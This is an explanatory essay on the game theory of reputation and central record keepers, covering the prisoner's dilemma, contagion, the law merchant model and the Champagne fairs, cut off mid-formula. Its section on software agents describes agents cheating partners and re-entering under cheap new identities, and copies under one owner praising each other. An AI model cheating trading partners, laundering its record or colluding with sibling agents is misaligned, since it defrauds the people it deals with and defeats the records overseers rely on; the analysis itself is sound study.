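# Central Record Keepers and Reputation as Support for Cooperation Among Autonomous Agents

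## Why cooperation among strangers needs a record

A central record keeper stores information about agents' past conduct and reports it to their prospective partners. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, so long as each chooses its own actions. Credit bureaus keep such records on borrowers, and the online marketplace eBay keeps them on its sellers. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory on this subject, notes that eBay's buyers and sellers can live thousands of miles apart and often trade only once, and that the courts take up only the most egregious cases.

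A bad rating harms a seller only because later buyers read it and may stay away. Reputation can therefore support honest dealing without police or courts, but only under certain conditions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe those conditions fairly exactly.

### A single deal and a repeated one

The usual model of a single deal is the prisoner's dilemma. Two traders each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be honest or to cheat. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the trader who chooses the row.

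| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1 | −β, α |
| Cheat | α, −β | 0, 0 |

Here α is greater than 1, so cheating an honest partner yields more than honesty does, and β, the victim's loss, is greater than 0. Another assumption is that α − β is less than 2, so the pair gets less in total when only one cheats than when both are honest. The examples below mostly use α = 2 and β = 1.

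A trader does better by cheating whatever the partner does, getting 2 instead of 1 against an honest partner and 0 instead of −1 against a cheat. If the traders meet only once, both therefore cheat and get 0, although each could have had 1 if both had been honest. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium of the single deal, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither trader can gain by changing strategy alone.

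Repeated trade can make honesty the better choice. Suppose the same two traders meet every period, and each is honest until one of them cheats, after which both cheat for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a trader puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It is close to 1 when trade is frequent and close to 0 when the next deal is far off. Lasting honesty is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ), while a trader who cheats gets 2 at once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore worth more than cheating when δ is above 0.5. With δ = 0.9 it is worth 10, but with δ = 0.3 it is worth only about 1.4, so the trader cheats.

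The threat in this example is believable because once both traders expect cheating, neither gains by being honest alone. The punishment is therefore itself an equilibrium. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when the players' strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history of play. Sequential equilibrium extends this requirement to games where players have seen only part of what happened and must form consistent beliefs about the rest.

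The same reasoning applies to groups of more than two players. Large groups have trouble cooperating because their members do not see everything. Wolitzky shows that if they did, the patience such strategies require would not rise with group size.

### A new partner every period

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) used the prisoner's dilemma to study medieval merchants, who often promised later delivery of goods to people they might not see again. They first asked what happens when partners change but information is complete. Their answer uses adjusted tit-for-tat, a variant of the strategy in which a player copies the partner's last move. In the adjusted version, a trader cheats only if they kept to the rules last period and their partner broke them. A rule-breaker must therefore be honest with the next partner while that partner cheats.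 The rule-breaker loses β in that exchange and then returns to good standing.

Two temptations could upset the arrangement. One is to cheat an honest partner. This brings in an extra α − 1 today, but in the next period the offender gets −β instead of 1, a loss worth δ(1 + β) today. The other temptation arises on the day of punishment, when the offender could cheat back and get 0 instead of −β. That saves β but leaves the offender in bad standing, with the same punishment to face a period later, and so again costs δ(1 + β). Neither temptation is worthwhile if

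δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

With α = 2 and β = 1, both terms equal 0.5, the same as for fixed partners. But with α = 1.5 and β = 4, a δ of 0.1 is enough to deter the first offence, while offenders will not submit to punishment unless δ is at least 0.8.

The trader who does the punishing was not the one cheated, but has two reasons to punish in this game. Punishing is profitable in itself, since it means cheating an honest partner and collecting α. A trader who fails to punish has also broken the rules, and becomes the next target. When third parties treat an agent according to how it treated others, researchers call it indirect reciprocity. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) stress in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that it relies on people having some information about their partners' past behavior.

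In their second result, Milgrom and colleagues remove that information. They borrow a matching rule from the economist Robert Townsend, in which two endless lines of traders move past each other in opposite directions. No two traders ever meet twice, and nothing a trader does can affect the people it will meet later, even through intermediaries. Each trader knows only its own dealings. In every equilibrium of this game, everyone cheats at every opportunity, because a trader's future does not depend on its present conduct and each deal is therefore a single prisoner's dilemma. This holds however patient the traders are, whether δ is 0.1 or 0.99.

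Milgrom and colleagues argue that the obstacle to cooperation is the cost of producing and passing on information about who cheated whom. Infrequent meetings are not the obstacle, because the full-information result holds however partners are matched, even if they never meet again.

### Punishment by contagion

A finite population can punish cheats without keeping any record. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when members know nothing beyond their own experience. Each player is honest until a partner cheats, and from then on cheats everybody. The first victim therefore cheats the next partner, who does the same, and eventually the original offender meets people who cheat too. If δ is high enough, that prospect outweighs the gain from cheating, and nobody cheats in the first place.

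At first, the infected group roughly doubles each round. With random matching, contagion takes about ten rounds to reach half of a population of a thousand and about twenty to reach half of a population of a million. Meanwhile, the offender keeps collecting α from people it has not reached. For α = 2, a rough calculation puts the lowest workable δ at about 0.93 for a thousand players and 0.965 for a million, compared with 0.5 at any population size under full information. This threshold rises slowly with population because the time contagion needs grows only logarithmically, so the patience required is not the scheme's most serious weakness.

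A harder problem is that victims may not want to cheat in turn, as Kandori's strategy requires. A patient player who is cheated in the first period knows that very few others can be infected yet. Staying honest would slow the spread, which may be worth more to that player than cheating. Kandori's strategy is a sequential equilibrium when β is large enough that a player loses a lot by being honest with cheats, but Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that the required β becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

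Glenn Ellison solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In his solution, all players see the same random number after each period, and it sometimes signals an amnesty, after which everyone is honest again. Amnesties make contagion less severe. Ellison set their frequency so that a player who has seen no cheating is indifferent between staying honest and starting to cheat. One more cheater matters less when many people already cheat, so a player who has seen cheating strictly prefers to join in. Under Pei's rule for the frequency, punishment continues each period with probability δ*/δ, where δ is the players' discount factor and δ* is the discount factor at which they would be indifferent without amnesties. In the population of a thousand, with δ = 0.98, that means an amnesty about one period in twenty. Sufficiently patient players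 can get a similar effect without the shared random number by treating the game as several separate games and playing them in rotation.

Contagion is criticized more for its fragility than for its problems with impatient players. Kandori wrote that a little noise causes "complete breakdown of cooperation in the community", and that innocent players necessarily suffer. Ellison answered that the version with amnesties survives small amounts of noise, because each outbreak ends after a limited time. This is true of isolated mistakes in a population of fixed size, but it does not cover a population that grows while the error rate stays the same. Ellison also conceded that one "crazy" player who always cheats would be harder to deal with than random slips.

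Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, model a population in which some players always cheat and nobody knows how many. If players cannot recognise one another, cooperation in large groups is impossible, whatever strategies they use and however patient they are. A self-interested player can always imitate a permanent cheat, and only a marked fall in the general level of honesty could deter this. When the number of cheats is already uncertain, one more changes that level very little. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the average payoff of the players who are not permanent cheats. With α = 2 and β = 1, in a population of 10,000 where each member has a 1% chance of being a permanent cheat, the bound is about 0.08, compared with a payoff of 1 under full honesty.

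Recognising faces or names helps cooperation less than one would expect. Players who meet the same partner often enough can treat each partnership as a separate repeated game, without relying on a community. Players who meet less often learn about only one other person per period, which is too slow. Wolitzky's survey reports that cooperation still fails when the population is large compared with 1/(1 − δ), roughly the number of periods that a player cares about. Cooperation is much easier to sustain when players can talk. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's constructions, players keep blacklists of people who have cheated, compare lists before each deal, and cheat anyone listed. This comes very close to an equilibrium once 1/(1 − δ) is large compared with the logarithm of the population, which is about 14 for a million players.

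Noise can still undermine cooperation when players know how past deals turned out but not who was to blame for the failures. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) let players see which of a partner's past deals succeeded and which failed. Deals between two honest partners sometimes fail, and the history does not show whether anyone cheated. They consider only equilibria in which a matched pair never settles on an outcome if both partners would prefer another available one. At α = 1.5, both sides are honest in at most 88% of meetings when one honest deal in twenty fails, and in at most 56% when one in nine fails. With any more noise, that share is zero. For α above 2, any noise at all eliminates cooperation. Fixed partnerships lose less as noise rises, because a failure in one does not set off cheating against outsiders.

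### What an intermediary can do

Shared blacklists are a kind of record held in many places. They depend on word of mouth, and in a market with millions of users the news may never arrive. Wolitzky concludes that cooperation in very large populations requires either lasting relationships or a central source of information about one's current partner. Kandori had already proved a broad positive result for cooperation in communities whose members carry visible labels, such as reputation or membership, but somebody has to issue and update those labels.

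An intermediary can do four jobs, and real institutions often combine them. The simplest is reporting, in which the intermediary collects accounts of past conduct and answers questions about it. The traders do all the punishing, either by refusing to deal with cheaters or by cheating them in return. Having one place to ask also saves a trader a good deal of work, since they would otherwise have to find out who their current partner dealt with last, track that person down and ask.

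Judging is a separate task because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a complaint is true. The law merchant, the private judge in the model of Milgrom and colleagues, heard disputes and told traders which others had left judgments unpaid, but had no power to seize goods. A ruling can matter even when it adds few facts. Wolitzky describes a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in which a seller can withstand a boycott by one buyer but not by two, and the buyers cannot talk to each other. A public ruling on the seller's conduct, if accurate enough, lets them coordinate a boycott, which keeps the seller honest.

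An intermediary may also act for the parties. Game theorists call it a mediator when agents let it play for them by a known rule. It then controls their conduct directly instead of reporting it to others.

Enforcement means imposing penalties that ordinary traders cannot, such as taking property or imprisoning people. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the main advantage of state courts over private judges was lower cost. Once a court can collect a debt by force, traders no longer need to pay to learn about each new partner's past. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) examines how private intermediaries can supply information or enforcement for profit where no official legal system does. A record keeper in the strict sense only reports, so it depends entirely on traders to consult the record and act on it.

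### Why software agents are a hard case

Programs that buy and sell for their owners closely fit the model of changing partners. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for such programs, describes agents that choose and pay for online services by themselves, on open networks where anyone can offer a service under any description. Many of the payments are below one cent. Paying a third party to hold the money and assess the work can cost far more than the work itself, so the judging that merchants could afford may be too expensive for these trades.

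The theory also assumes that a player who cheats today can be recognised tomorrow. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains what happens when that fails: an agent weighs what it can grab now against the value of its reputation and the cost of building a new identity, and if the new identity is cheap, reputation alone may not restrain it. Under adjusted tit-for-tat with α = 2 and β = 1, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. If it can return under a new name for 0.05, and others treat newcomers as traders in good standing, the loss shrinks to 0.05 and cheating is profitable at every δ.

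Copying causes further trouble, because one owner can run many agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. Agents with the same owner can praise one another. A fault in one program also appears in all its copies at once, which is much closer to Ellison's "crazy" player than to independent slips. An operator can also replace an agent's code while keeping its name, so a long and honest record may describe a program that is no longer running. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with such replacements.

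## Setting up a record keeper: queries, appeals and fines

Milgrom and colleagues next added a private judge, the law merchant, to the game in which traders know only their own dealings and everyone cheats. In the basic version the judge is honest and makes no mistakes, and bribery appears only in an extension. "Law merchant" also refers to a supposed body of commercial law that medieval merchants made for themselves. The game requires only agreement on what counts as cheating, not a legal code of that kind.

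### The six steps of the game

Each period, two traders who have just met go through the following steps:

1. Query: each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. Trade: the two play the prisoner's dilemma.
3. Appeal: a trader who paid for a query may complain to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. Judgment: if the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge orders the partner to pay J. Otherwise there is no award.
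5. Payment: the cheater decides whether to pay. Paying costs f(J), which is at least as much as J, because assets may lose value on their way from one trader to another.
6. Record: the judge adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

A cheater who loses a case can simply walk away.

Milgrom and colleagues propose the same strategy for every trader. Each trader queries unless they have an unpaid judgment. If both have queried and neither has an unpaid judgment, both are honest. In every other case both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, since both get 0 when both cheat. If both queried and one cheated, the victim appeals. If the judge orders a trader to pay, the trader does so unless they already have other unpaid judgments.

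### The condition for honest trade

Checking five decisions one at a time is enough to test whether this strategy is an equilibrium. It is easiest to work backward from the end of the period.

Take a trader who has cheated, lost the case and has no other debts. Paying costs f(J) now. It also preserves the trader's good standing, which is worth 1 − Q in every later period (1 from honest trade, less the price of the query), or (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. A trader who refuses saves the money but earns nothing from then on. Paying is the better choice if

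f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The victim decides whether to appeal just before this. The loss β has already happened, so the victim only compares the cost of the appeal, C, with the award, J, and appeals if J ≥ C. Because f rises with the size of the payment, this is the same as f(J) ≥ f(C).

When the two traders choose their moves, cheating earns a trader α − 1 more than honesty but leads to a fine that costs f(J). Honesty is therefore the better choice if f(J) ≥ α − 1.

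Refusing to trade with a debtor requires no further condition. The debtor will cheat, so honesty would earn the trader −β, and cheating in return leaves the trader's own record clean.

Finally, traders must be willing to pay for the query. A trader who queries earns 1 − Q this period, while a trader who skips the query earns 0, because the partner notices and cheats. The query is worth its price if Q is no more than 1. The other conditions already ensure this, because if Q were 1 or more, good standing would be worthless and nobody would pay a fine to keep it.

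Together these give the theorem's condition:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Each trader then earns 1 − Q per period. The left-hand side is the value of future trade. The right-hand side is the larger of the temptation to cheat and the amount the cheater would have to give up for the victim to recover the cost of appealing. A workable fine exists whenever future trade is worth at least as much as each of these amounts.

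Suppose α = 2, β = 1, Q = 0.1 and C = 0.3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer, so that f(J) = 2J. The fine must cost the cheater at least 1. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 8.1, so any fine that costs the cheater between 1 and 8.1 works, and the victim receives between 0.5 and 4.05. The lowest workable δ is about 0.53, slightly above the 0.5 that traders need under full information.

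The victim's loss β does not appear in the condition. With α = 1.5, β = 4 and the same query and appeal costs as above, the law merchant needs a δ of only 0.4, compared with 0.8 under adjusted tit-for-tat, because an offender can regain good standing for much less than β.

### Setting the fine

If the fine is too small, an agent can cheat, pay it and still end up better off than by dealing honestly. In the example, if J is 0.4, the cheater gives up 0.8 and is left with 1.2, compared with 1 from an honest deal.

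A fine can also be large enough to deter cheats if imposed, yet too small to make an appeal worthwhile for their victims. Suppose that an appeal costs 0.8 and J is 0.6. The cheater would lose 1.2, which is more than cheating gains, but a victim would have to spend 0.8 to recover 0.6. Victims therefore don't appeal, and cheats keep their clean records.

Raising the fine helps only up to a point. With J = 5, the cheater would have to give up 10, which is more than all future trade is worth, and so would refuse. The victim foresees this and does not appeal, so an excessive fine deters cheating no better than no fine.

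The harshest penalty available is the loss of future trade, and a cheater can always choose that instead of paying a fine, so a fine cannot make the threat any greater. The fine gives victims a reason to report and offenders a way to resume trading. If the keeper only listed cheats and awarded victims nothing, cheats would face the same exclusion, but nobody would spend C to have a cheat listed.

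Even within the permitted range, a designer has reason to keep the fine low. Once J exceeds 2.3 in the example, a victim who appeals is better off than after an honest deal. This does no harm if the judge is never wrong, but it would reward false complaints if traders could fool the judge.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which discusses markets where AI programs trade for people, asks whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted permanently. In the law merchant game, a trader regains full good standing by paying once but is excluded forever after refusing once. No trader uses this route to a clean slate in equilibrium, but Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, singles it out as something that other institutions might copy.

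### The published examples

Milgrom and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three sets of numbers, assuming in each that half of any payment is lost in transfer. The table lists these numbers and adds the quantities that the condition compares.

| Q | C | α | δ | α − 1 | f(C) | Value of future trade | Cheater's cost f(J) | Victim receives J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
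| 0.50 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 7 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

(The values of Q and δ are rounded: 0.33 stands for one third and 0.67 for two thirds.)

The original table has one column for the penalty or judgment, with the values 1, 2 and 6. These match the cheater's cost f(J), and the victim receives half as much. If the victim in the top row received 1, the cheater would have to give up 2, which is twice the value of future trade, and so would not pay.

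In each of the three examples, the temptation, the cost of supporting an appeal and the value of future trade are equal, so only one fine works and δ is as low as it can be. More fines work if the agents are slightly more patient. In the bottom row, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the value of future trade from 6 to about 12.7, and any fine costing the cheater between those amounts would then work.

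In the bottom row, honest trade survives at a δ of 0.9 even though cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a query takes a third of the profit from an honest deal, and a complaint costs three times that profit. The award of 3 only covers the cost of the appeal, so the victim never recovers the original loss. The condition concerns deterrence, so it can hold even when victims are not compensated for that loss.

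In the other two rows the keeper makes honesty possible at a high price. Traders spend half of their gains on queries.

### Why traders pay to look at a clean record

A trader who checks a partner's record helps everybody else, because cheats fear the record only if people read it. The benefit to the trader is less obvious, because when everyone follows the strategy nobody has an unpaid judgment, and the trader pays Q for an answer they already expected. No future partner will find out whether the trader checked. Each trader would therefore prefer to save the money and leave the checking to others, but if all of them did so, traders could leave judgments unpaid without consequence.

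The game solves this free-rider problem by allowing appeals only from traders who have queried, so Q also buys protection in the current deal. If a trader skips the query, the partner cheats, knowing that the trader cannot appeal.

The partner must be able to see when a trader has skipped the query. If queries were secret, a trader could save Q and still get an honest deal, because the partner would assume the query had been made. A designer who copied the rule about appeals but hid the queries would bring back the free-rider problem.

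Selling queries also gives the keeper an income when there are no disputes, as is always the case in equilibrium. The payoff of 1 − Q includes neither the cost of appeals nor the value lost in transfers, but both affect whether the system can work. If 90% of each payment were lost instead of half, the lowest workable δ in the running example would rise from 0.53 to about 0.77, even though no trader would ever make one. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that the system would fail among traders who live far apart and whose wealth consists mainly of land or family connections.

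Real disputes occur because goods get damaged and honest people disagree. If one deal in twenty in the running example led to a valid appeal, with J = 0.5, appeals and transfers would cost about 0.04 per deal, compared with 0.2 for the two queries, so queries would remain the main expense. Milgrom and colleagues note that a cheaper and less accurate record might be enough where the temptation to cheat is small and future trade is valuable.

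The keeper tells a trader only whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Almendares contrasts this with blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can expose a party's entire transaction history, and calls so much information "overkill" for sustaining cooperation. The keeper's answer can be this short largely because the judge has already reduced a disputed history to a yes or a no.

### A keeper that nobody uses

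The theorem shows that honest trade is one equilibrium of the game, but there is another in which nobody queries, everybody cheats and nobody pays a judgment. A single trader who queried, traded honestly and then appealed would win a judgment, but the cheater would refuse to pay because no later partner will check the record. The honest trader would lose Q, β and C and gain nothing. This equilibrium exists whatever the fees, the fine and the discount factor, so traders may not use even a perfectly designed record keeper.

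Two traders cannot escape by agreeing to query each other, because a judgment only matters if later partners read it. Suppose that a share s of traders follow the law merchant strategy, the rest never query, and traders must decide whether to query before they know which kind of partner they have. Good standing is then worth s − Q per period instead of 1 − Q. In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and a fine costing the cheater 1, cheaters will pay the fine only if s is at least 0.21, by a rough calculation. If a query costs 0.5, s must be at least 0.61. An expensive keeper therefore needs many more users before it benefits them.

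For a record keeper to support cooperation, people must also expect others to consult the record and act on it. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) uses this kind of coordination as the basis for a general account of legal order in societies where all enforcement is decentralized.

### The Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues intended the game as a simplified picture of medieval trade, particularly at the Champagne fairs. These six yearly fairs, held in four towns of the county of Champagne, brought Flemish and French cloth dealers together with Italian and Provençal merchants, and were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants there did not have to query a judge before each deal. According to Milgrom and colleagues, the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing, so a trader could presume that anyone inside had paid any judgments against them.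 Checking merchants at the gate has the advantage that it does not rely, as the game does, on each merchant expecting the others to query. In their account, cheats also went to jail, a penalty the game leaves out.

Historians have objected to the role this account gives to private judges. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that "there were no private judges" at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held court throughout each fair, registering contracts and hearing complaints from unpaid creditors. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their rulings to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in Paris in 1306.

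Foreign merchants chose to use town and church courts, which competed with the counts' courts. At the autumn fair in Provins, a priory took over all justice in the town for seven days. Its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

From about 1260 the wardens could also pursue debtors who had left Champagne. They wrote to the authorities where the debtor was staying, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. When the mayor replied that the man owed nothing, they threatened to exclude London's merchants. Such threats did not always work quickly, and in one case the London authorities stalled the wardens for seven years. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that such bans enforced merchants' contracts before 1260,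 although the fairs had flourished for eighty years by then.

They do not deny that reputation mattered, and they consider it highly likely that informal enforcement existed. They suggest that merchants paid their debts before 1260 because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good. A merchant would therefore pay if the lost trade was worth more than the debt, which is close to the game's condition for paying a fine. In both accounts, the value of the debtor's future trade limits what a creditor can collect. In the game, other traders exclude the defaulter after paying to read a record, whereas in Champagne the risk of prosecution was enough to keep defaulters away, and merchants did not have to check a trader's record.

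The same public power could ruin a market. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. In January 1297, during a war with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs to the authorities' actions.

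Other historians have reached similar conclusions about medieval trade in general. Kadens (2004) argued that merchants' customs worked within a framework of public police power and might have failed without it. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that historians consider the case against a universal, independent merchant law conclusive. In the Middle Ages, the term *lex mercatoria* appears only in England, where it nearly always refers to special court procedures for merchants.

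### The defence, and what is left of the theorem

Defenders of the law merchant point to how old and widespread merchants' rules were. Benson (2010) cites research on Genoese documents that found many rules on credit, partnerships and agents were fully developed by 1180. *One More Time With Feeling* rejects the objection that private arbitration has always depended on the state. But the age and spread of the rules do not show who enforced them, and the evidence from Champagne is much more specific on that point.

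Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, offer a more careful defence. They found surprisingly little documentary support for the claim that merchants enforced rulings by shunning people who ignored them, but suggest that the threat may have worked so well that merchants seldom had to carry it out. The same is true in the game, where nobody in equilibrium ever has an unpaid judgment. But records of shunning would be just as scarce if merchants had paid because they feared prison, or if nobody had ever threatened to shun them. Their scarcity therefore doesn't favour any of these explanations, whereas charters, court records and appeals are positive evidence of public enforcement.

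The objection therefore seriously weakens the historical account. Economists have used the fairs to argue that private judges can support trade between strangers in countries without working courts, and that example no longer supports them. The objection does not affect the theorem, which describes what traders would do given certain costs and payoffs, whether or not such traders ever existed. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that their model was not set in any particular place or time. But the theorem now lacks a well-documented case of a large market that met its conditions without coercion to back it up.

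Critics had long complained that the theorem did not identify which real transactions would satisfy its conditions. Masten and Prüfer respond with a model in which traders differ in location, knowledge or other ways that affect trade. In their model, news of cheating travels best between similar traders, while courts can impose larger penalties but are worse at finding out what happened. Community enforcement therefore works best for relatively low-value deals between similar traders, and courts work best for high-value deals between dissimilar ones.

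Masten and Prüfer use this to explain why courts eventually took over. Milgrom and colleagues pointed to the lower cost of state courts, which mattered more as trade grew, but Masten and Prüfer emphasize changes in what merchants traded and with whom. From about 1180, better shipbuilding made it profitable to carry bulky goods to many more ports, and merchants increasingly dealt with people outside their usual circle. Champagne fits this sequence rather badly, because its public courts were already operating when the fairs became prominent.

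Another of their results, which applies to any record keeper, is that courts can weaken enforcement by reputation, because people will trade with a known cheat if they can sue. In the law merchant game, a trader who refuses to pay a fine earns nothing afterwards. If that trader could still earn w per period elsewhere, the most a fine could cost before the trader refused to pay it would fall to (1 − Q − w)δ/(1 − δ). In the running example with δ = 0.9, this limit drops from 8.1 to 3.6 when w is 0.5. When w is 0.8, the limit is 0.9, which is less than the gain from cheating, so no fine will deter it.

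Rival markets that do not share their records have the same effect as courts. Milgrom and colleagues thought this helped the Champagne fairs keep their lead, since a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and then return to Champagne with full trading rights. They acknowledged that their model does not fully account for trade outside a single centre.

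## Deciding what the record should contain

The law merchant heard each dispute, so a trader who cheated a known debtor kept a clean record. But hearings cost money, and many record keepers only log what agents did and let later partners draw their own conclusions. What they log then largely determines whether honest agents can punish cheats without ruining their own reputations.

### When punishment looks like cheating

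Suppose agent A has cheated several partners. Agent B looks up A's record and refuses to help. If the keeper stores only what each agent did, B's record now shows a refusal, just as if B had turned away an honest partner. Agent C meets B next, cannot tell the difference, and refuses to help B, which adds a refusal to C's record too.

A first-order record of this kind shows what an agent did but not to whom. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record second-order if it also shows what the partner did in the same deal, and interdependent if it can also reflect the partner's record at the time. They class eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order systems because users learn nothing about how a partner's past partners behaved. Airbnb offers a form of second-order information because users can look up the feedback a partner left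 about others.

Let P be the value today of the future trade that an agent loses by getting one more bad mark. The agent will be honest with an honest partner only if P is greater than α − 1, the gain from cheating. It will punish a known cheat only if P is less than β, the loss it would take by being honest to keep its record clean. A first-order record leaves out the context, so P is the same in both cases, and both conditions can hold only if α − 1 is less than β. With α = 1.5 and β = 4, any P between 0.5 and 4 meets both conditions. In the running example, with α = 2 and β = 1, no P does.

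Clark and colleagues prove that when α − 1 is at least β, the only strict equilibrium under any first-order record is for everyone always to cheat. (In a strict equilibrium, every agent strictly prefers the action it is supposed to take.)

### Scoring, standing and stern judging

Evolutionary biologists usually study this problem in a simpler game, where a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If two agents each act once as donor, helping corresponds to honesty and refusing to help corresponds to cheating, and α − 1 always equals β. A benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 give the running example. Each agent has a good or bad reputation, and discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones. After the donor acts, an updating rule, which biologists call a social norm, gives it a new reputation.

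The table shows three common rules as *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) defines them. The last column applies the paper's equations to a population of discriminators who all see the same reputations, when one assessment in twenty is wrong.

| Rule | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Share good in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
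| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 50% |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 95% |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 95% |

Image scoring is a first-order rule, and it does badly because it marks agents for refusing a marked partner, as happened to agent B. One false mark leads to a refusal, which puts a mark on the refuser, whose next partner refuses in turn. This continues until half the population is bad. Rarer errors slow the decline, but half the population still ends up bad.

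Under image scoring, discriminators also earn less than agents that help everyone. With b = 3 and c = 1, an unconditional helper is rated good 95% of the time and earns 1.85 per round, while a discriminator earns 1. Unconditional helpers therefore spread, and agents that never help can then exploit them. Morsky and colleagues note that scoring leads to a population that always defects.

Simple standing and stern judging both let an agent refuse a bad recipient and remain good. An agent that helps a bad recipient also remains good under simple standing, but becomes bad under stern judging, so agents must refuse bad recipients to keep a good reputation under that norm. The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa included both in the "leading eight", a set of norms that sustain a high rate of cooperation when everyone agrees on who is good.

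In their work on simple records, Clark and colleagues object that such rules need too much information, because B's standing depends on A's standing, which depends on the standing of A's earlier partners, and so on. This is a serious problem for a village or a loose network of traders, but much less so for a central keeper, which only has to look up A's current standing when B refuses to cooperate with A and does not need to store the history behind it.

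### Counting an agent's own bad marks

Some keepers nevertheless have only first-order information, and theorists have worked out how far it goes. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, considers a very large population playing the prisoner's dilemma. An honest "history repository", in the words of Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, shows each agent everything its partner has done, free of charge. An obvious strategy is to be honest only if neither side has ever cheated. This is a strict equilibrium if

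(α − 1)/α < δ < β/(1 + β).

The lower limit is the usual one, needed because impatient agents cheat. The upper limit exists because a very patient agent that meets a known cheat would rather lose β than spoil its own record. With α = 1.5 and β = 4, δ must lie between 0.33 and 0.8. More patient agents can avoid the upper limit by playing several separate games in rotation, as in Ellison's work on contagion. Mistakes are harder to deal with. Wolitzky points out that if agents sometimes make mistakes, play under such a strategy eventually declines into mutual cheating.

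Takahashi's main result covers every α and β, provided agents are patient enough. Each record has a score V between 0 and 1, and partners are honest with probability V. An honest move raises the score to V + (1 − δ)β(1 − V)/δ, while cheating lowers it to V − (1 − δ)(α − 1)V/δ. With α = 2, β = 1 and δ = 0.9, an honest move closes a ninth of the gap between the score and 1, and cheating lowers the score by a ninth. An agent with a perfect score that cheats gains 1 now, but its next partner is honest with a probability of only 0.89.

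These adjustments make every agent indifferent between honesty and cheating, whatever its partner's record, so agents have no incentive to look at the record. In *Community enforcement with observation costs*, Awaya (2014) notes that even an infinitesimal cost of looking up a partner's past overturns the result, though letting agents send each other free messages can restore it. The law merchant avoided this problem by refusing to hear appeals from traders who had not paid for a query.

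Clark and colleagues look for a more robust approach in their simple-records model, where the keeper only counts the times it has marked an agent as cheating. Newcomers start at zero, agents leave at random, and the keeper mistakenly marks an honest move as cheating with a small probability ε. An agent is in good standing as long as it has fewer than K marks, and two agents are honest with each other only if both are in good standing.

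K, the number of marks allowed before exclusion, can be set too low or too high. If one honest deal in fifty produces a false mark, an agent that makes a thousand honest deals will collect about twenty, so a small K would eventually exclude nearly everyone. But if K is very large, an agent with a clean record can cheat many times before it risks exclusion.

Even the best choice of K leaves some agents excluded, because punishing a cheat also earns a mark. Suppose a share s of agents is in good standing, and consider an agent one mark short of the limit. It earns 1 each time it meets a good partner and loses its standing the first time it punishes a bad one. If mistakes are rare and agents stay for a long time, its standing is worth about s/(1 − s). The agent will punish only if β exceeds this value, so s cannot exceed β/(1 + β).

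Clark and colleagues show that this strategy supports cooperation under rare errors and long lives if

α − 1 < β/(1 + β),

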